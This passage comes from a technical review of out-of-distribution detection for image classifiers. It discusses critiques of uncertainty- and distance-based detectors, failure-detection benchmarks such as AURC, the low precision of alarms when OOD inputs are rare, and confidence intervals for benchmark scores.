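The chosen setting may still suit the validation images better than the inputs the detector will receive in use. Even with a validation set for tuning each method, researchers can still choose between methods by their published test scores. They have published hundreds of papers on this task, many using the same few datasets, so some methods may be popular partly because they suit those datasets.

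### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object that detectors measure uncertainty or feature distance rather than whether an input is OOD, a problem that better tuning cannot fix. They trained a small network only on the cars and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate them. Detectors can make the opposite mistake with ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several labelled objects. If a network gives "desk" 50% and "monitor" 45% for a picture of both, its low confidence is reasonable, but a detector may flag the picture as OOD. Across several ImageNet networks, the AUROC for separating such photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

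The problem with distance explains the earlier case of a network that could not tell dogs from cats. Suppose a network separates cats from trucks by a single feature for fur, with cats near 1 and trucks near 0. A dog at 0.95 is 0.05 from the typical cat, while a hairless cat at 0.4 is 0.4 from the nearest class. The detector therefore ranks the dog as far more familiar, even though only the hairless cat is in-distribution.

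Density has a related problem. Li and colleagues consider ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data ranks inputs by how close they are to 0. If p is the chance that a random OOD value is larger than a random ID value, then p = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, and the AUROC of the perfect density model is

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.86

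A rule that treats larger values as less familiar scores 0.92, the best possible here, but it requires knowing where the OOD data lie. The evidence in Posterior Network is also a density, so the same limit applies to it.

Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD sets. Contamination explains some of these errors. One of the paper's main examples is the "striped" category of Textures, which contains zebras, an ImageNet class. But the scores were no better on ImageNet-OOD, which was checked by hand.

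### What larger models and outlier training change

Larger models performed considerably better. The table gives the FPR95 of softmax confidence for a ResNet-50 and for the largest model tested, a vision transformer pretrained on a very large collection of images.

| OOD data | ResNet-50 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 56.2% |
| Textures | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| iNaturalist | 70.3% | 44.8% |

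The transformer also had different training data, so size alone may not explain the improvement. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, and even with the largest model its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. They go too far in calling the shortfall from 1 irreducible, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate the same features better.

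Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the OOD sets tested for CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the known classes. The same study reports a significant loss on ordinary CIFAR-10 images too, but Zhang and colleagues, using the same sample images, found a drop only from 95.1% to 94.6%. The accuracy loss seems to occur mainly on shifted images.

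Adding a class for "anything else" also had limited success. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines.

They also argue that more in-distribution training data can make ensembles and similar methods worse at detection. These methods rely on uncertainty about a network's parameters, which disappears with unlimited training data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

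### A defence of imperfect detectors

A detector can be useful even if it doesn't answer exactly the right question, as long as its users know when it works. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results are good evidence that users can find out. They predicted a shortlist of suitable detectors for a trained network from eight measurements of its features and output layer, such as how tightly each class clusters, without using OOD data from that network. The predictor learned from one type of convolutional network and also worked on another. The best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best one available by 55–80% less than the strongest single detector did when used everywhere.

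This answers the complaint that nobody can choose a detector in advance, but only partly answers Li and colleagues' criticism. The best available detector may be on the shortlist and still miss most of the dogs, if all the detectors do.

Another defence is the task-based definition of OOD that Charpentier and colleagues accept. If a shape classifier misses a change of colour, its answers stay correct, so the miss does no harm. But the network that calls a dog a truck is wrong about its own task. The two cases differ in whether the prediction is right, and some researchers would instead test detectors on how well they catch wrong predictions.

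### Detecting the model's own errors

As with the depth models, OOD labels and error labels disagree whenever a model gets an unfamiliar input right or a familiar one wrong.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that methods meant to catch a classifier's failures should be tested on how well they do so. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers ordinary test images, corruptions, new subtypes of known classes, and new classes. It uses AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all thresholds. Suppose four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting one, two, three and then all four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average to an AURC of 0.146. A lower AURC is better, and a more accurate classifier also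 lowers it.

The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The scores for new classes are high partly because every prediction on them is wrong. If a share e of all predictions is wrong, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of e + (1 − e)·ln(1 − e). For house numbers, this comes to about 389 if the test used all of SVHN's test images.

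No method in the study beat softmax confidence across the full range of failures. Methods from OOD detection did best mainly on new classes, and did worse on the smaller shifts that Jaeger and colleagues consider more realistic. For example, on tissue images from a new hospital, the Mahalanobis detector scored 95.1 and softmax confidence 62.5, where lower is better. So even if uncertainty is the wrong way to measure how unfamiliar an input is, it may still be a good way to predict errors.

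Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated this detector with the true OOD labels, on 27 OOD sets and two types of network. When the OOD images came from new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on ID images. It missed more under corruptions and under deliberate attacks on the classifier. It also rejected many correct predictions. For example, brightening CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every mistake.

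They then compared six real detectors and found that the detectors ranked differently at catching OOD inputs than at catching errors. Their remedy includes leaving misclassified training examples out of the fit set. For one simple detector, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with no loss of precision.

Later work on monitoring largely accepts this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) evaluates detectors by whether they reject wrong predictions, whatever the source of the input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to camera-based aircraft landing, treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

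In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use one score to reject OOD inputs and another to reject likely errors, and accept a prediction only if it passes both thresholds. Adding the second score helped clearly on far-OOD data but only marginally on near-OOD data. One of their two measures uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so adding a score can never lower the result. A marginal gain by that measure may just come from having a second threshold to tune.

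OOD labels remain useful when there is no classifier to make errors, as in anomaly detection. A hospital may also want to know when a patient has an unfamiliar disease, because this is more informative than a warning that the diagnosis may be wrong.

### When OOD inputs are rare

Benchmarks usually contain thousands of OOD inputs, but such inputs may be rare in use. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector catches 90. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. With the same detection and false alarm rates, this percentage would be higher if OOD inputs were more common.

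| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, then for half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only 0.09% of ID inputs while still catching 90% of OOD ones. FPR95 doesn't measure whether it can, because it is calculated at a threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs. Whether it is acceptable for only 1.8% of alarms to be right depends on how disruptive a false alarm is, and asking for a second photograph is much less disruptive than stopping a car.

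The rarity of OOD inputs also strengthens Guérin and colleagues' argument. If the OOD inputs belong to new classes and the classifier gets 4% of ordinary inputs wrong, it misclassifies 3,996 ordinary inputs and all 100 OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector would catch only 2.4% of these errors.

The 5% false-alarm rate in this example is much easier to measure than the 90% detection rate, because a developer can estimate false alarms from ordinary inputs but has no representative sample of everything unfamiliar. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that dataset tests can compare detectors but cannot give an absolute detection rate for use. It suggests simpler checks whose effect can be estimated. For example, if half of a system's out-of-scope uses occur because a car has left Germany, a location check that catches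 99% of those will catch 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses.

### How much of a score is chance?

Retraining the same network from a different starting point can change a detector's score. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks for each CIFAR test. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour detector averaged 90.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a Mahalanobis detector averaged 84.2 with a standard deviation of 2.4. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, which is ±0.5 for the first detector and ±6.0 for the second. Their results for the full ImageNet come from a single network per method, so this variation can't be estimated from them.

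A small test set adds its own uncertainty. If A is the AUROC and n is the number of ID or OOD images, whichever is smaller, the standard error is at most

√(A(1 − A)/n)

An AUROC of 0.90 measured on 300 OOD images, the size of Hornauer and colleagues' sets for depth estimation, has a standard error of at most 0.017, so its 95% interval could be as wide as ±3.4 points. For an AUROC of 0.80 on NINCO's 5,879 images, the interval is at most ±1 point.

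Two detectors tested on the same images tend to do badly on the same ones, so their separate confidence intervals can overlap even when one detector is reliably better. A fairer method is to bootstrap the difference between their AUROCs. Each draw makes a new test set of the same size by sampling at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and the difference is calculated on that set. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

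Numerical precision can also affect how detectors rank. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so they can't be told apart. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9 to 94.9. A new method can therefore appear to beat softmax confidence because of rounding.

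None of these intervals accounts for a change of OOD data. The Prior Network's score on SVHN has a margin of only ±0.01, but the score falls by 40 points on CelebA. When an OOD set has many classes, researchers can include some of this uncertainty by resampling whole classes in the bootstrap instead of single images. The interval then reflects differences in difficulty between classes, which are large in NINCO.
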